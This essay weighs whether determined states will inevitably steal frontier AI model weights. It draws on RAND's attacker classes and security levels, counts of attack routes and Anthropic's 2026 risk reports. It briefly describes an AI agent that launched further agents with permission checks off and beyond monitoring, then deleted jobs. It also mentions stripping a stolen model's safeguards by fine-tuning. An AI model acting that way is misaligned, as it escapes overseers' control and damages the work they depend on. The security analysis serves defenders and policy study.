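# The argument that determined states will inevitably steal frontier AI weights

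## What model weights are and why a state might want them

Many people who build AI or work on AI policy believe that a capable state that wants a leading AI model will steal its weights, whatever the company that made it does to prevent the theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They use this belief to argue for particular policies, above all for publishing weights so that anyone can download and run them.

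### The file

A large language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software turns the text's tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce the prediction. The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. They are random at the start of training, so the first predictions are useless. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Everything the trained model can do, from using French grammar to finding flaws in software, comes from the final values of its weights rather than from rules written by hand.

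Storing those values takes room. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the sum is

10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes.

Engineers can round each weight to 8 bits and halve the file, usually with little loss of quality. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable in the world, mostly don't disclose how many weights their models have. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. RAND relied on an outside estimate that put the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's top model of 2023, in the terabytes, and expected later models to be substantially larger.

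A two-terabyte file of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about four and a half hours. But the file is very large compared with most stolen secrets. RAND considers its size an advantage for the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan of its layers and how they connect, but not the trillion numbers in its weights.

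The developer cannot keep the weights offline, because customers expect the model to be available at all hours. It therefore keeps copies loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet. In this debate, exfiltration means getting the weights out of the systems where the developer keeps them.

### Access and possession

Anyone can pay to use many frontier models, but a state might still want to steal the weights so that it can run a model on machines it controls. A paying customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can log each request, refuse some, close the account, or withdraw the model. An intelligence service that used a foreign company's model to help plan an operation would be showing its plans to that company.

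A service with its own copy of the weights escapes all of this. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, operate on the developer's side and are not copied with the file. Others are habits of refusal trained into the weights, which are copied but offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that a thief could strip out such safeguards and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. The usual way to remove them is fine-tuning, a short further round of training, here on examples in which the model complies. The developer cannot recall the stolen weights, which the same agenda calls the end product of a developer's entire investment.

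A rival with access to a model can copy part of its ability without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on the first model's outputs. This is known as distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation on an industrial scale.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

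RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. It considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

Running a single copy of a model takes modest computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip of the GPT-4 era, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model fills 25 of them, and the calculation itself needs more memory. Any state can supply the electricity, since 25 chips at up to 700 watts each draw at most 17.5 kilowatts, plus what the cooling and host machines use.

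A state that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model of that time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, and the cost a thief avoids has probably grown a good deal since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, puts the growth in computing power used to train frontier models at roughly fivefold a year.

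A state that can run one copy of a stolen model would still need thousands of chips to serve millions of people or keep thousands of copies working on research, and stealing the weights does not provide them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee therefore doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and could not match OpenAI's prices. Software is a smaller obstacle, because a competent team can adapt free programs for running large models. But developers also have their own methods for running a model quickly and cheaply, and their own scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Unless the thief takes these as well, the stolen model may at first be slower and less useful than the original.

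### What a state would gain

The most obvious gain is a capable model that no outsider can monitor or switch off. Banerjee writes that a thief could use a model without its safeguards for mass surveillance, weapons development and bioterrorism, among other things. A state could also sell the weights to other governments, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts they would fetch much. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it offers reasoning about motives but no evidence of what any state intends.

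The value of stolen weights depends on how far behind the thief is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee observes that if models anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the frontier weights add little to what a state could get for free. Both may be right about different models. A state gains most from stealing a model that the developer has finished, or nearly finished, and is using only in-house, and least from one that is sold publicly and has near equals that are free to download.

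Banerjee's example of the second kind is an imagined future OpenAI model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader. On this view, even an unreleased model may not be worth stealing if it doesn't speed up research. The strongest motive for theft therefore depends on how much AI systems contribute to building their successors.

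A thief would not learn much from the weights about how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish a weight file, which gives "immediate, deployable capability", from the methods behind it, which they call algorithmic insights and which give the capacity to build frontier AI over several generations. A stolen model reveals its architecture and some of the techniques used to make it. It would reveal more if the developer had trained it on internal research documents, because the thief could then question it about them.

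A stolen model also becomes outdated. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, matching the stolen model from scratch two years after the theft would take about an eighth of the computing power needed at the time of the theft. A state that relied on theft alone to keep up would have to keep stealing newer models.

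### RAND's attackers and security levels

"A capable state" is too vague to test, and most people in the debate now use a scale that RAND drew up in 2024 with help from security experts in government and industry. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection needed to stop attacks of that class.

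| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
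| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in two of them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget and ten times the staff of an OC4 operation, and it draws on access and infrastructure that the state has built up over decades. The argument centers on top-tier state attackers, meaning a leading state's intelligence services working at OC5 with one developer's weights as a top priority. A state that would merely like to have the weights, and assigns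 an ordinary team to get them, is an OC4 attacker.

RAND's figures suggest that such an effort would be rare. The US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea range from $400 million to $800 million. A billion dollars for one operation, even over several years, is a large share of either budget. But a state would need less than that in new money, because it can reuse tools and footholds it already has.

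SL1 requires the developer to use ordinary commercial security products, sensibly configured. SL2 requires the industry's best practice throughout the company and keeps the weights on servers, not laptops. At SL3, the developer gives fewer people access to the weights, requires them to use software designed to resist copying, and plans for a dishonest employee. SL4 enforces the limits in hardware instead of software at the critical points. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve users, on a network with no outside connection. All the weights get protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

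RAND words its claims less confidently for the higher security levels. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The SL5 wording allows that some operations would succeed and that nobody could be sure of stopping the rest. In 2024 RAND added that no one could yet reach SL5.

### The public record

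In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news story of 6 December whose headline refers to concern in the United States, describes the theft of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as something that might happen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, likewise writes of the misuse that could follow if someone stole the models, and relays a *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below SL3. Press coverage is weaker evidence than an expert survey, but a confirmed theft from either company would have been the obvious lead for such stories.

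Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving its model to outside researchers before it leaked, so the episode is weak evidence of how a closely held file would fare against an intelligence service. It is also hard to infer much from the lack of a confirmed state theft, because a successful one might never become public. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had stayed secret.

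Those who think theft is inevitable would argue roughly as follows. The weights of a frontier model are a single file that is extremely expensive to produce and cheap to run, and a few states can devote a thousand specialists and a billion dollars to stealing it. No company that has to use that file every day can hold off such an opponent indefinitely, so any state that wants the weights badly enough will eventually get them.

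## Strong and weak versions of the claim

The claim that any state that wants the weights badly enough will eventually get them can't be tested until its key terms are defined. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the claim because one takes "the weights" to mean those of every frontier model and the other those of just one.

### Which states, which weights and by when

The claim that every country with a capable intelligence service will inevitably steal frontier weights is much stronger than the claim that at least one of the few countries able to mount an OC5 operation will. The debate is mostly about those few, and mostly about foreign states. But RAND notes that protecting weights is significantly harder for a developer whose own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

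The claim that states will steal "the weights" can refer to the weights of at least one frontier model, the best one, or all of them. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing their best model's weights to theft in a given year. The chance that at least one developer loses them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The chance that the leading developer does is 20 percent, and the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. On the same figures, theft is likely, unlikely or very unlikely, depending on which weights the claim refers to.

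"Eventually" needs a deadline, because otherwise no number of years without a theft could count against the claim. A sensible deadline is when the weights stop being worth a top-priority operation, for instance because the state's own models have caught up. The date the model is trained also matters. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the measures SL5 would take. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind it, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. If the group succeeds, a claim that is true of models trained in 2026 could be false of models trained in 2030.

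"Inevitably" can mean that nobody could prevent the theft, that it is very likely, or that it is likely unless policy changes. Nevo, an author of RAND's 2024 report, takes the third view in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security, because a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI system. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which would make no sense if theft were impossible to prevent.

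### The strong, default and cost claims

Most of what people mean by "inevitable" comes down to one of three claims:

- The strong claim: no feasible defense can stop a top-tier state attacker from taking frontier weights.
- The default claim: with the security developers have or are on course to have, such an attacker will succeed.
- The cost claim: adequate defense is possible but would slow AI work so much that developers will not, or should not, pay for it.

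The strong claim covers defenses that nobody has built yet, so its meaning depends on which defenses count as "feasible". A defense should count if someone could build it in time and still run the model behind it, however slow the work became. This rules out erasing the weights. The definition shouldn't also require a defense to be cheap enough for developers to accept, because that would turn the strong claim into the cost claim. No defense is certain to work, so a reasonable standard for "stop" is that a top-priority operation would fail, say, four times out of five over the two years when the weights matter most.

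The default claim is a forecast about the path developers are on. In 2024 RAND wrote that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require immediate investment well beyond what that path seemed to offer. Even if such a forecast is right when made, it can be wrong three years later because developers or governments have acted on it.

The cost claim combines a prediction about what companies will do with a judgment about what they should do. Much of the evidence for the prediction is about speed. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, cites the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Those steps could slow the development of new models,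 so a company that takes them alone may lose ground to its rivals.

Someone can accept the prediction and reject the judgment, as a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research does in a personal post, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*. The post describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments, losing access to the newest models and hearing less about other teams' work. Its author expects these conditions to slow research a lot, including safety research, and thinks developers are at least several years from even a minimal SL5. The author still considers the delay a minimal sacrifice for a company whose product might cause extreme harm.

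The strong claim implies the default claim, because whatever security developers are on course to have is one of the feasible defenses, but the default claim doesn't imply the strong one. The cost claim contradicts the strong claim, because it assumes that adequate defense is possible. But its prediction that developers won't pay for adequate security supports the default claim. A person can therefore consistently hold the default claim with either of the others, but not all three.

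### Brundage's "security doomer"

"Security doomer", the best-known label for people who think theft is inevitable, covers two of these claims. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, began using the term in 2025, partly as a joke. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* defines a security doomer as someone who thinks that no defense can keep a sophisticated state from stealing AI systems, "or at least" that such a defense would delay AI research too much to be worthwhile. The first half of the definition is the strong claim, and the second is the "should not" part of the cost claim.

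The strong claim is that defense is impossible, and the weak claim is that it is too impractical for a company to accept. Refuting one does not refute the other. A vault that no state could open would refute the strong claim, but someone who thinks theft is inevitable could reply that no sensible company would work inside it. That reply is fair if they held the weak claim all along, but it is a change of position if they began by saying that defense was impossible.

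The definition also covers AI systems as a whole, including research ideas that an employee can memorize and take elsewhere. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of those ideas would cost too much, and defends only the narrower claim that developers can protect the weights of their most capable models.

The definition of "security doomerism" leaves out the default claim, that states will steal frontier weights if nothing changes, and Brundage accepts that claim. He writes that companies are adding security as fast as they think they can afford to, and that this won't be enough to keep sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems expected soon. So a person can reject security doomerism and still expect the thefts by default.

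### The argument in four premises

None of the three claims is enough to show that a theft will happen. Each describes what would follow if a top-tier state tried, so the argument also has to show that one will try, and keep trying. It has four premises:

1. Motive: some top-tier state wants the weights enough to give them top priority.
2. Persistence: political and other costs will not make it stop.
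3. Opportunity: each serious attempt has a real chance of success.
4. Accumulation: the chances add up across routes, developers and years before the weights lose their value.

How much each premise has to establish depends on the version of the claim.

| Premise | Strong claim | Default claim | Cost claim ("will not") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The state wants the weights even when the best defense makes them very expensive to steal | The state wants them at today's level of difficulty | As for the default claim |
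| Persistence | It keeps trying for years, through failure and exposure | A few attempts may be enough | A few attempts may be enough |
| Opportunity | The chance is real against every feasible defense | The chance is real against present and planned security | The chance is real against the security developers will pay for, and small against the best they could build |
| Accumulation | Small chances have to add up to a large one in time | Each chance is already large, so few are needed | As for the default claim |

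*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, relays Anthropic's expectation that the incentive to steal weights will grow as other ways of extracting a model's abilities close. Stricter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation both push a rival toward theft. But a strong motive weakens the "should not" part of the cost claim. If a state would spend a billion dollars to get a model, protecting it is probably worth a good deal of delay.

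The evidence for opportunity is easy to overstate. RAND listed 38 routes of attack in nine categories and used expert opinion to score how likely one operation in each attacker class would be to succeed with each route. It asked the experts to assume that the target was an average technology company at SL1, except where the route was aimed at a particular defense. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The scores show that top-tier states have many workable tools, but they don't measure how often a whole operation would succeed against a better-defended developer.

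RAND adds that when many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single attempt. This hardly affects the default claim. If present security gives a state a 60 percent chance each year, theft is already more likely than not in the first year, and the chance within two years is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. The strong claim, however, may depend entirely on repeated attempts. If the best feasible defense cut the yearly chance to 5 percent, the two-year chance would be about 10 percent, and the defense would comfortably meet the four-in-five standard. Supporters of the strong claim would have to show that no defense can get the yearly chance that low, or that the weights stay valuable for much longer than two years.

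### Three invented thefts

Suppose first that a top-tier state steals a model that its developer released two years ago and has since replaced. The theft confirms only the loosest version of the claim, that states will at some point get some formerly leading weights, because the default claim is about weights still at the frontier. The developer may also have guarded the old model less carefully than its new ones. The theft would be much more worrying if investigators found that the newest model sat on the same servers behind the same protections.

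Suppose a state steals the best model of one of five frontier developers and nothing from the other four. The theft confirms that a state can get at least one set of frontier weights, and it confirms the default claim for that developer. The state has the best model in the world only if it stole from the leading developer. The theft adds little support to the claim that states will get every frontier model, and nobody could tell whether the other four had better security or the state never tried to steal from them. The difference between getting one model and getting all five may not matter to a state that needs only one good one.

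In the third case, a theft succeeds six months after the model's release. If the weights are still worth a top-priority operation, the default claim is confirmed for that developer. But the defense held during training, through any period when the developer used the model only in-house, and for the first six months of sales. A prediction that states would take each new model as soon as it existed would therefore be wrong. And if the main benefit of stealing the weights was a head start in automated AI research, the thief may have missed much of it.

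None of these thefts would confirm the strong claim, because each shows only that one defense failed. The cost claim would need evidence about decisions inside the company, such as records showing that managers knew of an adequate defense and rejected it because it would slow the work.

### What would count for or against each claim

Considerable evidence supports the default claim. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company aims its protections at criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown methods of attack as out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them. The *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 also supports the claim, but is weaker evidence. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the story and that Anthropic disputes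 the ratings, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

This evidence barely supports the strong claim. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a top-tier state stole the weights of a developer at SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminals and insiders, so the theft would be about as likely if SL5 worked as if no defense did.

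RAND says that defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state is not currently feasible with off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. This resembles the strong claim but is limited to existing products and practices. RAND concluded that engineers would have to develop several of the SL5 measures, and it left out any measure that required novel research or might not be feasible. Some of the experts it interviewed did hold the strong claim, saying that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Such wide disagreement among specialists is a reason to doubt both extremes.

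The strong claim may also hold for some weights but not others. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections for developing and training models and for using them in-house. RAND thought more research was needed before a model serving customers could meet SL5. A defense that worked only for in-house models would refute the claim for what may be the most valuable weights but leave it unresolved for the others.

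To refute the strong claim, someone would have to show that a top-tier state made stealing a well-defended developer's weights a top priority for years and failed. Intelligence records or a defector's account might show this. A few years without a known theft would not, because a successful theft might stay secret, or states might not have tried hard. One failure could be luck, so the evidence would need to include several failures or a clear explanation of why the defense held. Failure in a long trial attack by a friendly intelligence service with similar means would be nearly as convincing, and such a trial would be easier to arrange.

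The same kind of record would refute the default claim if the developer had only the security that companies have now or plan to have. The cost claim is easier to check, because outsiders could see much of the evidence. A developer that adopted adequate security and kept pace with its rivals would disprove the prediction and remove the main reason for the judgment. If it adopted the security and fell far behind, the prediction would still be wrong, but the judgment would have more support. If the SL5 Task Force gives developers a working option by 2029 and they don't use it because it would slow them down, the prediction will have been right.

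## Why developers look easy to penetrate

People who think a top-tier state has a real chance of stealing frontier weights can point to how much a developer has to defend. An attacker needs only one way in, so the developer has to block dozens of kinds of attack across thousands of employees and contractors, code and machines that change every day, and equipment that other companies make and run.

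### Thirty-eight routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the attacker classes, lists 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. A route made the list if the researchers found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret.

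They scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. A 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means a chance above 80 percent. The table counts the routes in each category that scored 4 or 5, a chance of at least 60 percent, for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), ordinary state operations (OC4) and top-tier state attackers (OC5).

| Category of attack | Routes | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
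|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
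| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All categories | 38 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Top-priority state operations have their largest advantage over other attackers in physical access and human intelligence. A crime syndicate (OC3) has at most a 20 percent chance of placing an agent among a company's new hires, compared with 40 to 60 percent for an ordinary state operation and more than 80 percent for a top-priority one. An armed break-in has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success for an ordinary state operation and 60 to 80 percent for a top-priority one. Even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of tricking employees, and every class from OC3 up has more than 80 percent.

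These numbers are less certain than they look. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the routes, and it describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts agreed much more closely about criminals than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. The estimates are therefore least certain for the attackers and attacks that matter most to the argument. RAND warns that they may be too low, because states probably have kinds of attack that outside experts have never heard of. A state that already has the tools can also cheaply carry out an attack that would be expensive to develop from nothing.

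### Employees and contractors

RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND places an insider in the same class as a team of ten professional hackers with a million dollars, because access makes up for any lack of money or technical skill. A state can bribe or threaten an insider, and RAND gives either approach a 60 to 80 percent chance of working in an ordinary state operation and more than 80 percent in a top-priority one.

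A developer's exposure to insider theft depends on how many people can reach the weights or change the systems that guard them. Total headcount overstates this exposure, since most employees never need to handle the weights. In 2024 RAND urged developers to reduce the number of people with access, and said they had not yet fully carried out its urgent recommendations, including this one. Tighter access also helps against outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's computer starts with that employee's permissions.

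Contractors add to the number of people with access to a developer's models. According to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors vetted them. In April 2026, contractors who label data for outside vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but never reached the weights, so the breach is evidence of weak control over contractors, but much weaker evidence about the security of the weights.

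### Code and machines that change daily

A developer keeps weights in several places at once, and RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, use inside the company, the public service, and the premises of other organizations that run the model themselves. Engineers move weights between these settings and keep rewriting the software in each. Any change made after a security review can introduce a mistake or leave an extra copy in a less secure place. RAND gives each of its two classes of state attacker more than an 80 percent chance of exploiting such copies at an average technology company.

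Developers' code probably changes faster than it used to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's model Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's production systems. This gives engineers more new code to check, but AI models can also help them look for flaws, so the net effect on security is uncertain.

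*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two incidents that suggest how long a fault can go unnoticed. For eleven months, a setting that exempted the feedback vendors from Anthropic's biological-weapons filters also switched off the records of what the filters would have caught. In the other incident, outdated instructions led an AI agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. Neither incident involved an outside attacker or a loss of weights, but an intruder who wanted to stay hidden for months would look for gaps like these.

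In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls security "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that it has to get many small things right. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centers, because it is building more of its own. With that much left to do, Anthropic is still some way from the security it wants, and the system it is trying to secure will have grown by the time it finishes.

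### Suppliers and cloud hosts

Developers rent machines from cloud companies, buy chips from a few makers, and build on software written by others. RAND lists three ways to attack a developer through its suppliers: through the services and equipment it uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and the vendors that hold its information. For the first two, RAND estimates that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success and that both classes of state attacker have more than an 80 percent chance. At SL3, it expects a developer to monitor and secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

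Cloud hosts are a particular concern because they physically control the machines that run the model. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips need them unencrypted to compute with them. This gives someone inside the hosting company a large advantage over a distant hacker. Confidential computing would reduce that advantage by using hardware encryption to protect data from the machine's operator even while a program is using it. In 2024, RAND included it among its urgent recommendations and reported strong industry support, but considered it harder to introduce than the others.

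### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing the risks of its models, introduced a set of weight protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic wrote the standard to protect against criminals, activist hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It covered state-sponsored programs only where they use broad, untargeted techniques.

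The standard now covers fewer insiders than it once did. Anthropic's policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that the text at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic calls the revision minor, but it is a substantial change for the question of state theft, since an employee working for a foreign intelligence service is one of the most obvious ways to reach the weights. The revision also made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic published its report on implementing the standard in the same month.

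The change started a dispute over who counts as an insider. Critics argued that hundreds of people at the cloud companies hosting Anthropic's models may have the opportunity and motive to take the weights. Some of those companies compete with Anthropic, so a theft by their staff would look like the corporate espionage that the standard covers. Anthropic replied briefly that the May 2025 change had addressed the concern. The critics inferred that Anthropic regards cloud staff as insiders and senior executives at those companies as sophisticated insiders, whom it no longer commits to stopping. They objected that nobody would guess this from the policy.

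Nobody in the dispute alleged that a theft had happened. If a foreign service recruited an engineer at a cloud company to steal weights, it would make little difference whether Anthropic classified the engineer as an insider, because the standard excludes both state-compromised insiders and targeted state operations.

In August 2026, Anthropic said that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders, or states using novel methods of attack, which extended a position it already held. The company expects the task to get harder for three reasons. The incentive to steal weights is growing. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in quality, which leaves more to attack. And AI capabilities are improving faster than defenses, so determined attackers gain more quickly than developers can respond.

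The admission is credible because a company has little to gain from telling customers that states could steal from it. But Anthropic knows its own systems far better than those of its rivals, and a company can be blamed for less if it promises less. The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Any of them might slow or expose a state operation, even if that threat is out of scope. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, since the public version omits caveats on six of the ten.

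### The reported SL3 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* drew on security reviews to place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. One of the stories that followed, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), describes the companies' protections as insufficient against sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers.

Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems has some merit. Outsiders cannot see much of what SL3 requires, such as who has permission to open which files or how closely staff watch the logs. In 2024 RAND itself said that judging whether real systems meet its requirements is challenging and even controversial. However, an outside reviewer can miss gaps in security as easily as controls.

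The ratings also match Anthropic's own account of its security. Anthropic says it defends against criminals and corporate spies, but it excludes sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, and its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, so Anthropic should rate at about SL3 or slightly below. The ratings are also plausible for the wider industry. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that the lower security levels require.

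If the ratings are right, a state may not even need a top-priority operation. Ordinary state operations are far more common and already a class above the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. RAND generally placed each protection at the lowest security level where the matching attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. In its table of scores, nine routes (eight according to its text) are within reach of states but not of any class up to OC3. One of them is planting an agent among new hires. Protections aimed specifically at these routes first appear at SL4 or SL5. A developer could therefore meet every SL3 requirement and still have nothing designed to keep such an agent out, although its insider-threat program might catch one later.

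Anthropic could be right that the assessments underrated its security and still be exposed. If they were too low by a full level, Anthropic would be at SL4, one level below what is needed to stop a top-tier state attacker.

### From exposure to probability

This is good evidence for the default claim, mostly because SL3 is meant to stop attackers with a hundredth of the staff and a thousandth of the budget of a top-priority operation.

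A high score for one of the 38 routes may mean only that the first step is easy, because the scores assume a target at SL1 and count partial progress as success. RAND's summary says that vulnerability to just one route can, in most cases, compromise an organization's security, but that does not make the list 38 separate chances of losing the weights.

Suppose a theft takes three steps: getting into the company's network, reaching the weights, and getting a copy out before anyone stops it. Give the attacker 20 independent routes for the first step, each with an 80 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion, so the attacker is practically certain to get in. If the next two steps have chances of 30 and 20 percent, the chance of a theft is

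1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

With 40 ways in instead of 20, it would still be 6 percent. A defense that every route has to pass, such as a limit on outgoing data, can matter more than the number of routes.

Real routes aren't independent, either, because how well a security team spots intruders affects the chance of success on many of them at once. If twenty routes all depend on the same team missing an intruder, an attacker is much less likely to succeed on at least one than if the routes were independent.

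Multiplying the probabilities of each step can underestimate the attacker's chance of success. If an operation has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and the attacker gets one try at each, it would succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). But a top-priority operation lasts for years, so the attacker can often repeat a failed step or switch to another route, which raises the chance of success. How much it rises depends on whether the developer notices the failed attempts.

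## Whether a defense against top-tier states is possible

Weak security today supports the default claim, but the strong claim also covers defenses that nobody has built yet. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but this is little evidence for the strong claim, because RAND meant only that engineers had not yet developed several of its measures.

### What SL5 asks for

A developer at SL5 does everything RAND lists for the four lower levels and much more. Its rules for moving data would stop even an authorized employee from taking large amounts out of the room that holds the weights. Guards supervise everyone who enters and regularly inspect the devices inside. Engineers add noise and delays to the system so that outsiders can't infer secrets from its timing or stray signals. The developer makes its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable sources.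 If the isolated system breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault.

RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, because a top-tier state may know of several secret flaws at once. If each layer failed half the time, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight would let through one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a bribed administrator who could switch off five of the eight would leave the developer with three.

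The largest gap in defenses in 2024 was in protecting models that serve customers. Banks and internet companies already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that use a key on request and never release it. RAND recommended developing similar devices for model weights, which are vastly larger than keys and need far more computing power to use.

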